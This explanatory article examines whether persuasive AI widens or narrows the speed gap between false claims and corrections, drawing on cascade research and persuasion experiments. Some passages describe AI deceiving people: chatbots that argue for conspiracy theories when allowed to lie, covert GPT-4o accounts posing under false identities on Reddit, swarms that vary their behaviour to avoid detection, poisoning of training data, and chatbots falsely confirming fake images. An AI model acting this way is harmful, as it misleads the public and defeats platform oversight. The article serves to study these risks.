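# Persuasive AI and the speed advantage of falsehood over truth

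## What a speed advantage is, and where AI could change it

The speed advantage of falsehood is the tendency of false claims to reach a given number of people sooner than true claims or corrections do. Jonathan Swift wrote in a 1710 essay that "Falsehood flies, and the truth comes limping after it". According to O'Toole's *variation on a theme* (2023), this line is behind the quip about a lie travelling halfway around the world, which people wrongly credit to Mark Twain. *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), a study of Twitter by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, made the modern version of the idea famous. Since then, language models, AI systems trained on text that can write and converse, have become able to argue for either side of almost any question at very little cost. Whether they widen or narrow the gap between a falsehood and its correction is still in dispute.

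On August 16, 2025, hours after a 5.6-magnitude earthquake in southeast Queensland, Australia, a Facebook user claimed that a road bridge near Maryborough had collapsed and posted a picture of its deck hanging in the river. The bridge was still standing, and the picture was an AI fake, probably made by altering a real webcam view. The local council's camera at the bridge publishes a new image every 30 minutes, so evidence against the claim was public almost from the start, but people still shared the picture widely. The council and the state's reconstruction authority posted warnings on Facebook. Wise's *Shaky claims about 'collapsed' Qld bridge spread after quake* (2025), a fact check by the news agency AAP, came out on August 27, eleven days after the post. By then the same user had posted a picture of the bridge intact, claiming that a construction team from China had rebuilt it in four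 days.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines misinformation as false or inaccurate information that people share without meaning to deceive, and disinformation as false, inaccurate or misleading information that someone creates and spreads to deceive. The bridge picture may have begun as a hoax, a joke or a bid for attention, but many of those who shared it presumably thought it was real, so the same image could be disinformation when first posted and misinformation when shared. Because outsiders can seldom tell what someone intended, researchers who track how claims spread often leave intent aside. Vosoughi and colleagues count anything inaccurate or misleading as misinformation, whatever the poster's motive.

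Persuasion is a change in what someone believes, favors or intends to do, caused by a message or conversation. Experimenters usually measure it by comparing the average answers of people who received the message with those of a similar group who did not. Debunking is persuasion aimed at a false claim that a person already believes or has at least encountered; the Queensland council's warning is a small example. Prebunking, or inoculation, means warning people before they encounter a false claim, or teaching them to recognize the trick behind a whole family of claims. In *Prebunk* (2026), the US fact-checking site Lead Stories describes a series of viral videos, each with an alarming, made-up weather alert for a single state. Readers in states not yet targeted can then recognize the pattern when a video about their own state appears.

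### How a post spreads

On a social network, a post spreads when people who see it reshare it to their followers, some of whom reshare it again. The original post and all its reshares form a tree called a cascade. A single claim can have many cascades. If ten people each post the same rumor and nobody reshares their posts, there are ten cascades of size one.

The size of a cascade is the number of people in the tree, meaning the original poster and everyone who reshared. The audience is usually much larger, because size doesn't include people who saw the post but didn't reshare it. Depth is the length of the longest chain of reshares from the original post. Maximum breadth is the largest number of people at any one step of the tree. If a celebrity posts something and 100 followers reshare it directly, the cascade has size 101, depth 1 and breadth 100. If the 100 people instead reshare it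 one after another, each from the person before, the size is the same, but the depth is 100 and the breadth is 1.

Depth can mislead, though, because one long straggling branch is enough to make an ordinary broadcast look deep. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed a measure that takes in the whole tree. Structural virality is the average distance between participants: take every pair of people in the cascade, count the reshare links on the path between them, and average. For a cascade T of n people, with d(i, j) the number of links between persons i and j,

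ν(T) = [1 / n(n − 1)] × Σ d(i, j), summed over all ordered pairs.

In a pure broadcast, almost any two resharers are two links apart, connected through the original poster, so the value stays near 2 however large the broadcast grows. It is 1.98 in the celebrity's cascade above and 34 in the chain of 100 reshares. Goel and colleagues point out that the measure can also be misleading, because two large broadcasts joined by one long thin path would score high even though most people wouldn't call the result viral.

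All these figures describe the finished tree. The tree's growth depends on infectiousness, the chance that a person who sees a post passes it on. Because growth compounds, a modest difference in infectiousness can make a large difference in how long a post takes to spread. In an invented example, a true post and a false post start with 100 viewers each, and every reshare reaches 20 new people. If 6% of the true post's viewers reshare it, the first 100 viewers produce 6 reshares and 120 new viewers, and each round of viewers is 1.2 times as large as the one before (0.06 × 20 = 1.2). If 10.2% of the false post's viewers reshare it, each round is 2.04 times as large as the one before.

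| Round | Total viewers, 6% reshare | Total viewers, 10.2% reshare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 220 | 304 |
| 2 | 364 | 720 |
| 3 | 537 | 1,569 |
| 4 | 744 | 3,301 |
| 5 | 993 | 6,834 |
| 6 | 1,292 | 14,042 |
| 7 | 1,650 | 28,745 |

The false post is 70% more infectious than the true one. If a round lasts an hour, the false post passes 1,500 viewers in three hours and the true one in seven. The gap grows with the size of the audience. To pass 100,000 viewers, the false post needs 9 rounds and the true one 29. For very large audiences, the number of rounds is roughly inversely proportional to the logarithm of the growth factor. The logarithm of the false post's growth factor, 2.04, is almost four times that of the true post's, 1.2, so the true post needs almost four times as many rounds.

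The effect is even greater when growth factors are near 1. If 4% of viewers reshare the true post, its growth factor is 0.8. A false post that is 70% more infectious has a reshare rate of 6.8% and a growth factor of 1.36. The false post passes 1,500 viewers in round 6, while the true post never reaches 500 because each round is smaller than the last.

Most real posts fall below that line. Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020), in *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, calculated the equivalent factor, the average number of further reshares that each reshare sets off. It was 0.46 for tweets about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 0.90 for a collection of tweets with web links from October 2010. Both factors in the table are therefore high, closer to those of a rare hit than an everyday post. Below 1, the total audience has a ceiling, equal to the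 starting audience divided by one minus the growth factor, and higher infectiousness mainly makes the audience larger. With 100 viewers to start, a factor of 0.5 leads to a total of 200 viewers and a factor of 0.85 to 667. The slower post then differs more in size than in timing, and a comparison of how long two posts took to reach 1,500 people would leave it out.

The example simplifies real sharing in other ways. Followers overlap, so a post runs out of new viewers. Gleeson and colleagues fit their data better by assuming that people who follow many accounts are less likely to reshare any one post. Rounds also vary in length.

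A correction starts after the falsehood, and the delay matters because the falsehood's audience compounds. Suppose that a platform attaches a warning to the false post in the table, and that the warning cuts the reshare rate from 10.2% to 4%. If the warning appears before the viewers of round 1 decide whether to reshare, the post reaches about 1,120 viewers in total. If it appears two rounds later, the total is about 4,965. A correction that spreads as a separate post is at a greater disadvantage. Even if its audience grows by the same factor of 2.04 per round, starting three rounds late keeps that audience less than an eighth as large as the falsehood's.

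### Reach, persuasion and correction

Speed is one part of what a falsehood does to people. Jennifer Allen, who studied vaccine headlines on Facebook as a doctoral student at MIT, described the rest in MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024): "Potential harm results from the combination of persuasion and exposure." Corrections then take some of the harm back. So the effect of a falsehood depends on how many people it reaches, how far it moves each of them, and how much of that movement a correction undoes and how soon. As a rough product,

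remaining effect = reach × average shift × (1 − share undone).

In another invented example, a false post reaches 10,000 people and raises their belief in the claim by an average of 2 points on a 100-point scale, for a total of 20,000 points. A longer and much more convincing argument for the same claim raises belief by an average of 10 points, but only 1,000 people read it, for a total of 10,000. The less convincing post therefore has twice the total effect. If a correction then reaches 30% of the post's audience and reverses half of the shift in those people, it undoes 15% of the post's effect, leaving 17,000 points.

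The share undone is small here because it is the share of the audience that sees the correction multiplied by the share of the shift that the correction reverses, and neither is likely to be close to 1. People often keep relying on a false claim after accepting that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The formula also leaves out time. A fact-check eleven days later did not help a driver who turned back from Maryborough on the day of the earthquake, and a correction that arrives the day after an election can correct voters' beliefs but comes too late to change their votes.

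The simplest way AI could affect reach is by increasing the supply of posts. *Australian news sensationalised with clickbait AI images* (Summers, 2026) describes a Facebook page run from Sri Lanka that poses as an Australian news site and posts AI-generated pictures as if they were photographs from the scene of breaking news. Increasing supply has a different effect from increasing infectiousness. In the worked example, doubling the starting audience from 100 to 200 brings the 6% post past 1,500 viewers in round 5 instead of round 7, while raising its reshare rate to 10.2% gets it there in round 3. An operator who uses a language model to write fifty versions of a claim and keeps the one that people reshare most is increasing infectiousness. One who posts all fifty from fifty accounts is increasing supply, and may produce fifty small cascades that each look unremarkable. A health agency or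 a newsroom can do the same things with accurate posts, but it has fewer versions to choose from because it has to stick to what happened.

AI's new contribution to persuasion is conversation. A leaflet gives every reader the same argument, but a chatbot can respond to each reason a person gives for believing something. That helps whoever is using it. If models argue equally well for true and false claims, the outcome depends on which side uses them more. If accurate evidence makes arguments stronger, true claims have some advantage in every conversation, even when both sides have the same model. Much of the disagreement over persuasive AI is about which of these is the case, and under what instructions to the model.

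AI might help the truth most directly by speeding up correction, which is slow largely because it depends on human labor. Somebody has to notice a claim, check it, write the correction and publish it, and a model could shorten each step. A person who doubts a picture can also ask a chatbot about it immediately, without waiting for a fact-checker, but the answer may be wrong. After an attack on a train near Huntingdon in England in November 2025, users asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, about an AI-generated image of an injured man in a carriage. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) reports that Grok said the image "appears to be a genuine photo", and that the AI overview in Google's picture-search tool described it as a still from a BBC report. People who checked the image with these tools therefore received false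 confirmation that it was real.

Prebunking works earlier, on the first two quantities. A forewarned viewer may be less inclined to believe a false post or pass it on, and a fall in the reshare rate compounds just as a rise does. AI could make it practical to produce warnings for each new genre of fake. But people who hear many warnings may start to doubt true posts as well, which would also slow the spread of truth.

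How fast a claim spreads and how well it persuades are different properties, and evidence about one does not settle the other. Reshare records show who passed a post on and when, but not whether they believed it, since people also reshare things to mock them or to ask friends whether they are true. Persuasion experiments assign people to read a message or talk with a chatbot, so they measure how far it changes the views of those who receive it, but not how many people would have stopped scrolling for it or shared it. A claim's strangeness may even make people more likely to share it and less likely to believe it.

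## Four answers and the case for each

Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* divides the ways of winning people over into symmetric and asymmetric weapons. Symmetric weapons, such as violence, rhetoric and emotional documentaries, work equally well for either side. A health institute can film a smoker with lung cancer, a tobacco company can film someone whose cancer came from asbestos, and the better film wins whatever the facts. Logical debate is an asymmetric weapon. Under good conditions it works better for people who are right, because they have better evidence to present. People who rely on symmetric weapons may still win, but only, in Alexander's words, "by coincidence".

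Much of the disagreement over AI and falsehood is about whether language models give more help to liars or to people telling the truth. Some researchers think they help liars more and will widen the gap between a falsehood and its correction. Others think they help the truth more and will narrow the gap. Skeptics expect little change either way, because few people will pay attention to what the models produce. A fourth view is that a model helps whoever controls it, so the outcome depends on how companies design models and platforms.

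People don't divide neatly among these answers. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand helped run experiments in which a chatbot talked people out of conspiracy theories, and later ones in which chatbots talked people into them. In January 2026, they and 20 others published a warning about AI-run fake accounts in the journal *Science*.

### AI widens the gap

Inventing a claim usually takes less work than checking it, as with the fake picture of the Maryborough bridge. Language models make both less work, but only the checker has to find out what happened. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) cites research in which generative tools let propagandists publish more without losing credibility, and in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by humans.

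Liars also have more arguments to choose from. Suppose one persuader has ten accurate arguments for a true claim, and another has a hundred invented arguments for a false one. Suppose too that how convincing the arguments are follows the same bell curve for both, and that each persuader uses the best one. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred is 2.51 above it, so the liar leads by 0.97. With a thousand invented arguments, the lead grows to 1.70. The honest persuader can overcome this lead only if being true in itself makes an argument more convincing by more than that amount.

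Researchers use "truth advantage" to mean how much more a persuader moves people when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. Before testing it, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) gave a reason for each side in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. True claims have more and better evidence behind them, but a model that may lie can make the most compelling argument imaginable. To do so, the model also has to know which argument is best. Schroeder and colleagues think AI will solve this problem by trial, because AI-run accounts could test many variants on real users and spread the most successful ones "at machine speed".

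Schroeder and colleagues are mainly concerned about fake agreement. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate on a shared goal while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts posted near-identical messages on rigid schedules, and platforms caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. A swarm could vary its slang, posting times and personas. It could also plant the same story in communities that seldom agree and have its members like one another's posts until the story appeared to have support everywhere, which Schroeder and colleagues call a "synthetic consensus".

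Such a consensus works on people who reason sensibly and whose only mistake is to believe that its voices are independent. Suppose a reader gives a rumor a 10% chance of being true and thinks any stranger is 1.5 times as likely to vouch for it if it is true as if it is false. Ten strangers vouching for it independently would multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, and raise the reader's estimate to 87%. If one operator runs all ten accounts, they count as one voice at most, and the estimate should not go above 14%.

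Honest groups could run swarms of their own, but Schroeder and colleagues argue that the two sides wouldn't cancel out, because social media feeds often reward outrage, fear and group loyalty over nuance, and honest groups cannot ethically use the impersonation and deception that make a malicious swarm effective. On this account, AI is an asymmetric weapon that favors falsehood, a possibility that Davis Kingsley raised in reply to Alexander, according to the LessWrong wiki page *Asymmetric Weapons*.

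The falsehoods may also contaminate the tools people use to check claims. A pro-Kremlin network known as "Pravda" copies its articles across hundreds of web domains that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues infer that the network mainly targets the software that collects text for training language models. If enough of the text ends up in the training data, a later model will repeat the false stories to people who ask it whether they are true.

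Everything else depends on the step from output to influence, which has the least evidence behind it. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that relying on human operators limited its speed and its ability to experiment. They describe their own forecasts as conditional. Their case would be weakened most if a well-disguised AI swarm were found to have run for months and still reached mainly the same 1%, because that would mean labor costs had never been the obstacle.

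### AI narrows the gap

The opposite argument is that people often lack good answers to false claims, and AI can supply them. Believers in a conspiracy theory differ in which version they believe and why, and a friend who wants to argue with them seldom knows the particular claims. Rand told MIT Sloan that such theories may be hard to debunk because "it's hard to marshal just the right set of facts". Rand, Pennycook and Thomas Costello suspected that many believers had never heard a good answer to their own arguments. A language model can take in a person's reasons and draw on a vast amount of information to answer them, the two things MIT Sloan says debunking requires.

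Patience was also scarce. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Rand said that condescension didn't make human experts less effective at changing minds, but it did make people less interested in talking to them. A model can stay polite even when it answers the same objection fifty times.

The argument also depends on people responding to evidence, which psychologists used to doubt. An influential study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that corrections could backfire and strengthen a false belief. When other researchers failed to reproduce the effect, the two teams ran a larger study together and found that fact-checking mostly didn't backfire. Costello, Pennycook and Rand later found that a conversation with a chatbot lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, according to Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy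 theories* (2024). Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* reports that those who felt persuaded mostly credited the chatbot's use of evidence, and that Costello saw "cause for optimism" about people's willingness to update their beliefs.

Alexander's essay explains why this could matter beyond the laboratory. It lists conditions for a productive debate: two people talk to each other by choice, respectfully, with no audience to impress, and keep to an agreed subject. A private conversation with a chatbot meets most of them. But Alexander also wanted both parties to be open to changing their minds, and a chatbot instructed to debunk a theory is not. Alexander conceded in 2017 that debate of this kind "doesn't scale", works slowly and succeeds only with people who will talk in good faith. Language models remove at least the problem of scale,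 since a million people can have the conversation at once.

The philosopher Dan Williams makes a broader case that doesn't depend on deliberate debunking. Social media shifted influence from experts to popular opinion, Williams argues in a passage quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), and language models shift it back. Williams coined the word "technocratising" for this effect in a March 2026 essay, "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", as Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes. Williams builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews, who, according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, calls the models "epistemically converging" because they bring people's pictures of reality closer together, while social media pulled them apart. Millions of people who ask about vaccines or election results would then get roughly the expert view through ordinary use. Language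 Log points to survey evidence for this idea, but also to reports of "AI psychosis", in which long conversations with a chatbot seem to feed a user's delusions.

Both versions depend on the quality of the answers. Supplying more evidence favors the truth if people are convinced by its accuracy, but favors neither side if they respond to anything that looks like evidence. The results in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) fit either possibility. Across four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems changed minds more than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did. The advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster, since coached human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and length. That is good evidence that detailed answers were scarce, but it doesn't show that the details have to be true to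 persuade people.

Misleading people with statements that are each true is called paltering. Alexander's essay mentions that tobacco companies paid for accurate research into other causes of disease so that people would think less about smoking. A model with a large store of facts has plenty of material for paltering.

The most damaging result for the narrowing argument would be that chatbots persuade people of false claims as well as they correct them. Costello and colleagues found this for conspiracy theories when the models had permission to lie. A more modest argument survives, that most people, most of the time, will talk to models whose makers want them to be accurate. That argument depends more on the quality of everyday answers than on how persuasive a lying model can be. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) isn't encouraging on that point. It compared the links in AI search results with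 those in traditional search, and found that AI search had significantly more low-credibility sources and fewer high-credibility ones. It also describes a large experiment in which adding references raised people's trust in AI answers even when the references were wrong. A poor source can still support a correct sentence, so the comparison of links doesn't show that the answers themselves were worse.

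### AI changes little

The cases for harm and for help both assume that persuasive AI will have an audience. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, doubts that it will have much of one. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he accepts the experimental results, including a study in which conversations with language models moved more than 42,000 people in the UK by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. But he calls persuasiveness "the 'easy' part" and says it is harder to get someone's attention or to shift a view they already hold.

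In 2023, Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier used supply and demand to argue against fears that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personalized. They argued that people who want false stories already have more than they can read, and that most other people pay such stories little attention. If fans of a certain rumor have time for 20 posts a day and their feeds already offer 500, they will still read 20 when the feeds offer 5,000. On quality, in their view, people who make false stories could already make them look better but often don't bother, because their audience doesn't ask for it. A personalized message, however good, still has to reach the person it was written for.

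Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods, including the cost of reaching voters. The model's text costs almost nothing, so a saving of only a quarter to a half suggests that most of the money is spent on reaching people.

Another problem with conversation is that people have to agree to take part. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese column whose title means roughly "AI persuades by drowning you, not by understanding you", discusses a *Science* news feature and reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI. If each of the 73 moved by 10 points, the average across all 8,000 would move by less than a tenth of a point. People can see a post in their feed without first agreeing to. Simon reports that conversation was 41% to 52% more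 effective than a single fixed message, so the message had about two-thirds of the effect of conversation, though only among people whom the experimenters had assigned to read it.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) extends the argument to politics in general and predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce at scale, and that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. The same limits apply to corrections. A debunking chatbot has to attract the people who need it, and believers who distrust official sources have little reason to start a conversation with it. Simon therefore expects the bottlenecks to limit persuasive AI "for good and ill".

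Skeptics can also point to the lack of visible effects from AI persuasion, even though AI companies have sold capable chatbots for years and any campaign or intelligence agency can use them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the researcher Karthik Tadepalli reasons that if these systems persuaded better than experts in ordinary life, the results ought to be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, Linch draws a more cautious conclusion from similar evidence. Linch puts AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between an average person's and an average professional's, and trusts impressions of real-world effects more than experiments Linch considers contrived. The lack of visible effects is weaker evidence about covert campaigns than about open ones, since a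 successful covert campaign would leave few signs for outsiders to find.

This whole case depends on attention staying as hard to win as it has been, and it may not, because people increasingly go to chatbots of their own accord for recipes, homework and news. The Huxiu column itself raises the possibility that if one AI system becomes the entrance to search, shopping and political information, small shifts per conversation could give its owner great power. Some people also seek out arguments. Linch describes a covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post opinions and invite others to change them. Researchers from Zurich ran anonymous accounts there with the model GPT-4o, some under false identities, and the accounts did better at changing minds than about 98% of human users.

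Small effects can matter too. Alexander calculated in 2017 that changing 2% of minds would have flipped three of the previous four US presidential elections. The strongest evidence against the skeptics would be a measurable change in opinion among ordinary chatbot users, outside any experiment, that researchers could trace to what the chatbots told them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* allows that something similar could happen. It predicts the largest political effects where AI lets weaker actors produce and monitor content that they previously couldn't, and where a state that controls AI development builds its preferred story into the models.

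### Design decides

Costello and colleagues draw a different lesson from the fact that true and false arguments persuade equally well. In their view, people in a conversation are moved by a large quantity of relevant claims, which they can't check while they are talking. They write that the process is "truth-blind" from the listener's side. If that is right, a language model is by default a symmetric weapon, equally useful for promoting truth and falsehood. But a company has a good deal of control over which arguments its model will make.

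In experiments by Costello and colleagues, instructing models to use only accurate arguments (a "truth constraint") cut their power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left their ability to debunk them roughly as strong as before. One commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories even without that instruction, while models from three other companies usually complied. Since these are all capable systems, the difference presumably comes from how their makers trained them. Costello and colleagues conclude that "sustained, deliberate design choices" could make models favor the truth.

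Platforms make similar choices whenever they change what they recommend or label, because those changes influence what share of viewers pass a post on. Even small differences in that share compound. Schroeder and colleagues also belong partly in this group, because they expect swarms to do most damage where feeds reward coordinated posting and platforms don't check who is behind it. They propose continuous searches for suspicious coordination, which wouldn't require anyone to rule on what is true, and optional warnings on posts that probably come from swarms.

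Well-meant credibility labels can also fail. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) models what happens when an AI system labels a post and people then judge it one after another, seeing what earlier people decided. If everyone has seen the same label, their agreement partly reflects the label, just as agreement among ten accounts run by one operator reflects the operator's view. Stronger reliance on the label protects the crowd's judgment when the label is right but makes errors harder to correct when it is wrong. Changing the label's strength, timing or appearance only trades that protection against the ability to correct errors.

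Based on the model, platforms may be able to avoid this trade-off. The most reliable remedy in the simulations was to give different users different AI signals. Platforms could also show which judgments people reached independently, or send a post to expert reviewers when agreement forms slowly, because slow agreement is a warning that the AI may be wrong. These results come from simulated crowds, and real users may pay far less attention to a label or to one another.

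The weak point of this answer is its claim that designers can decide the outcome. Costello and colleagues began with a version of GPT-4o from which further training had removed virtually all safeguards, which shows how fragile a company's choice can be. People who want to deceive will use whichever model has the fewest restrictions, and openly released models make it easier to find one. If they can always get a persuasive model cheaply, restrictions at the leading companies will protect those companies' own users but do little about posts that come from elsewhere. Platforms' incentives are another weakness, because fake accounts raise the engagement figures from which platforms earn money, as Schroeder and colleagues point out. They add that a government with the power to force changes could use it against its critics.

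There is also a hint that truth's advantage doesn't come only from design. When Costello and colleagues asked people to write mock social media posts after talking with a chatbot, debunking conspiracy theories changed what people were willing to share far more than promoting them did, even with models that were effective promoters. If that holds for real posts, truth has an advantage in sharing that no company built in, and AI's effects on truth and falsehood are less symmetric than changes in belief alone suggest.

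### Where the answers diverge

All four answers take some position on whether false news spreads faster than true news, so that question comes first. If false news spreads faster everywhere, a model that produces more false posts adds to an existing advantage, and Schroeder and colleagues are right to worry about a race between the two sides. If it spreads faster only for certain topics or on certain platforms, the advantage comes partly from how those platforms work, and design could reduce it.

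Once a person is listening, the question is whether AI persuades better when it tells the truth. The example of ten true arguments against a hundred invented ones illustrates the two forces at work, and only experiments can show which is stronger. The evidence from conspiracy theories counts against the idea that people generally believe true claims more readily than false ones. But people may judge claims about a familiar policy or a simple fact differently, and a short post gives them less to examine than a conversation does.

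The skeptics' case depends on how far AI-made falsehoods reach people outside experiments. Counts of fake images or fake accounts measure supply, which nobody doubts has grown. Deciding between the skeptics and those who fear swarms would require evidence of how many people saw the material, whether they were already inclined to believe it, and whether they acted differently afterwards.

A language model can draft a correction in seconds, but the draft helps only if it is accurate, people trust it, and the platform shows it before most of the audience has moved on. The case that AI will narrow the gap therefore depends on shortening the correction delay, the time between a post's appearance and a visible correction on it, by enough to matter. People who expect the gap to narrow also hope that chatbots will help users who ask about a claim themselves.

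The last answer is to prepare people in advance by warning them. Warnings have to reach people, just as corrections do, and they help only if they make people better at telling true claims from false ones.

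## Whether false news really spreads faster than true news

The usual evidence that false news spreads faster than true news is a single study of Twitter. Vosoughi and colleagues could search every tweet since the service began in 2006, so the hard part was deciding which claims were true. They relied on six fact-checking sites: Snopes, PolitiFact, FactCheck.org, Truth or Fiction, Hoax-Slayer and the urban-legend pages of About.com. When two of these sites had investigated the same claim, their verdicts agreed 95% to 98% of the time.

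### Following 126,000 cascades

Twitter users sometimes reply to a doubtful tweet with a link to a fact-check. Vosoughi and colleagues collected about 500,000 English-language tweets that linked to fact-checks and kept those that replied directly to another tweet. They provisionally gave the original tweet the fact-checkers' verdict. Since people sometimes link to the wrong fact-check, the researchers used software to score how closely the tweet's wording matched the fact-check's headline. They discarded pairs that scored below 0.5, read those between 0.5 and 0.9 themselves, and accepted the rest. They then searched the archive for other tweets with the same picture, link or text, collected all the retweets, and removed accounts that looked automated. That left about 126,000 cascades, which spread 2,448 separate claims.

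Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster, even when the person saw someone else's retweet, so the researchers had to infer each tree's branches from follower lists. If Carla retweeted Ana's tweet after Ben did, and she followed Ben but not Ana, they assumed she got it from Ben. If she also followed Ana, they credited Ana.

True cascades took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people and 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10. The top 1% of false cascades commonly reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely got past 1,000. Political falsehoods reached 20,000 people nearly three times as fast as other falsehoods reached 10,000.

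The supplement to the paper gives the totals from which the lower rows of this table follow.

| | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,699 | 490 |
| Cascades | 82,605 | 24,409 |
| Cascades with at least one retweet | 39% | 25% |
| Average people per cascade | 43 | 8 |
| People in the largest cascade | 46,895 | 1,649 |

Most tweets of both kinds were never retweeted, including 61% of the false ones and 75% of the true ones. The researchers compared the sizes of the false and true cascades with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. They found a gap of 0.134, about the difference between the 39% of false tweets and the 25% of true tweets that were retweeted. So the two kinds differ most in whether anyone retweets them at all. The gap in average cascade size, 43 people for false tweets and 8 for true ones, comes mostly from a small number of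 very large false cascades.

The sixfold figure compares how long true and false cascades took to reach 1,500 people. The largest true cascade had 1,649 people, so every true cascade in the comparison had gathered at least 91% of its final participants by that point. The largest false cascade had gathered only about 3% of its participants when it reached 1,500. Cascades slow down as they run out of people willing to reshare, so the figure partly compares the last stretch of a few true cascades with the early growth of much bigger false ones.

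False claims in this sample also reached more people on average when counted by claim instead of by cascade. True and false claims had about 50 cascades each on average, but a false claim's cascades involved roughly 2,100 people in total, compared with about 410 for a true claim. However, true claims were more likely to have over 1,000 separate cascades. Some true stories evidently spread because many people posted them independently, which a comparison of single cascades mostly misses.

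### Why people passed the false claims on

People who spread false claims had fewer followers on average, had joined Twitter more recently and were less active than those who spread true ones. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore looked at the decision to retweet. Their statistical model covered about 3.7 million opportunities to retweet a claim and controlled for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status. The odds of a retweet were 70% higher for a false tweet than for one that was true or only partly true. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the increase in probability is slightly less than 70%. If 6% of viewers would retweet a true claim, for example, about 9.8% would retweet a false one. A verified badge had a larger effect than falsehood, with an odds ratio above 4.

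Their explanation was novelty. They took 4,769 people who had retweeted a claim in the study and sampled tweets that had appeared in those people's feeds during the previous 60 days. A topic model, software that describes a text as a mixture of subjects, sorted everything into 200 subjects, and the researchers measured how far the retweeted claim lay from the person's usual feed. One of their three measures was

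uniqueness = 1 − cos(topics of the claim, topics of the feed),

which is 0 when the mixtures are the same and 1 when they have nothing in common. False claims scored higher on all three. But the measure captures an unfamiliar subject, and a surprising statement on a familiar subject would score low. The researchers do not claim that novelty caused the retweets.

They also counted emotional words in the replies. Replies to false claims had more words of surprise and disgust, and replies to true ones had more words of sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. The difference in surprise was the largest, which fits the novelty explanation. In *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) reanalyzed the same cascades to see whether emotional language went with wider spread, and their results fit that explanation less well.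 False cascades outdid true ones most when the language around them suggested anticipation, anger or trust. Surprise, fear and disgust, which were more common around false claims, had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. So the emotions that distinguish false claims do not seem to be the ones that go with their widest spread.

People may also share a striking claim without caring much whether it is true. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) explains the higher retweet rate this way, comparing sharing to gossip, which people pass on for social reasons.

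Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that people, not bots, were responsible for the gap. Detection software classed 13.2% of the accounts as bots, including 14% of those spreading false claims and 10% of those spreading true ones. Adding these accounts back to the data increased the size of true and false cascades by similar amounts. The conclusion covers only the bots of 2006 to 2016 that the software could recognize, and the software would have counted a well-disguised AI account as a person.

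### Which claims get checked

Nobody fact-checks most of what appears on Twitter. A claim entered the study only if one of six sites had investigated it and someone had posted the result under a tweet. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this limitation in Marginal Revolution's *Does fake news spread faster on Twitter?* (2018), about a week after the paper appeared. He pointed out that the data cover only "rumor cascades", so they can't show how much false news there is compared with true news, or how far true information travels by other routes. Most people believe that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, but not because of a chain of retweets. One of the researchers encouraged a broader reading in MIT Media Lab's *How Lies Spread Online*, which described the data as covering "all of the major true and false stories" on Twitter.

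The way fact-checkers choose posts can make false news appear to spread more than true news when the two spread equally well. Suppose 1,000 posts are false and 1,000 are true, and 50 of each go viral. Fact-checkers choose false posts partly for the harm they may do, so they favor viral ones, checking 25 of the 50 viral posts and 25 of the other 950. They check true posts that sound odd, regardless of audience, so they check a tenth of each group, or 5 viral posts and 95 others. In the checked sample, half of the false posts went viral, compared with 5% of the true ones.

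Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated the objection and built a second sample from claims that none of the six sites had checked. Software picked out 300 stories that were spreading on Twitter between June and December 2016. Three students discarded 131 that were not rumors or that the sites had already covered, then researched the remaining 169 online. Working separately, they all agreed on the verdict for 90% of the cascades. False claims again produced larger, deeper and faster cascades. People retweeted 27% of the false tweets at least once and 16% of the true ones.

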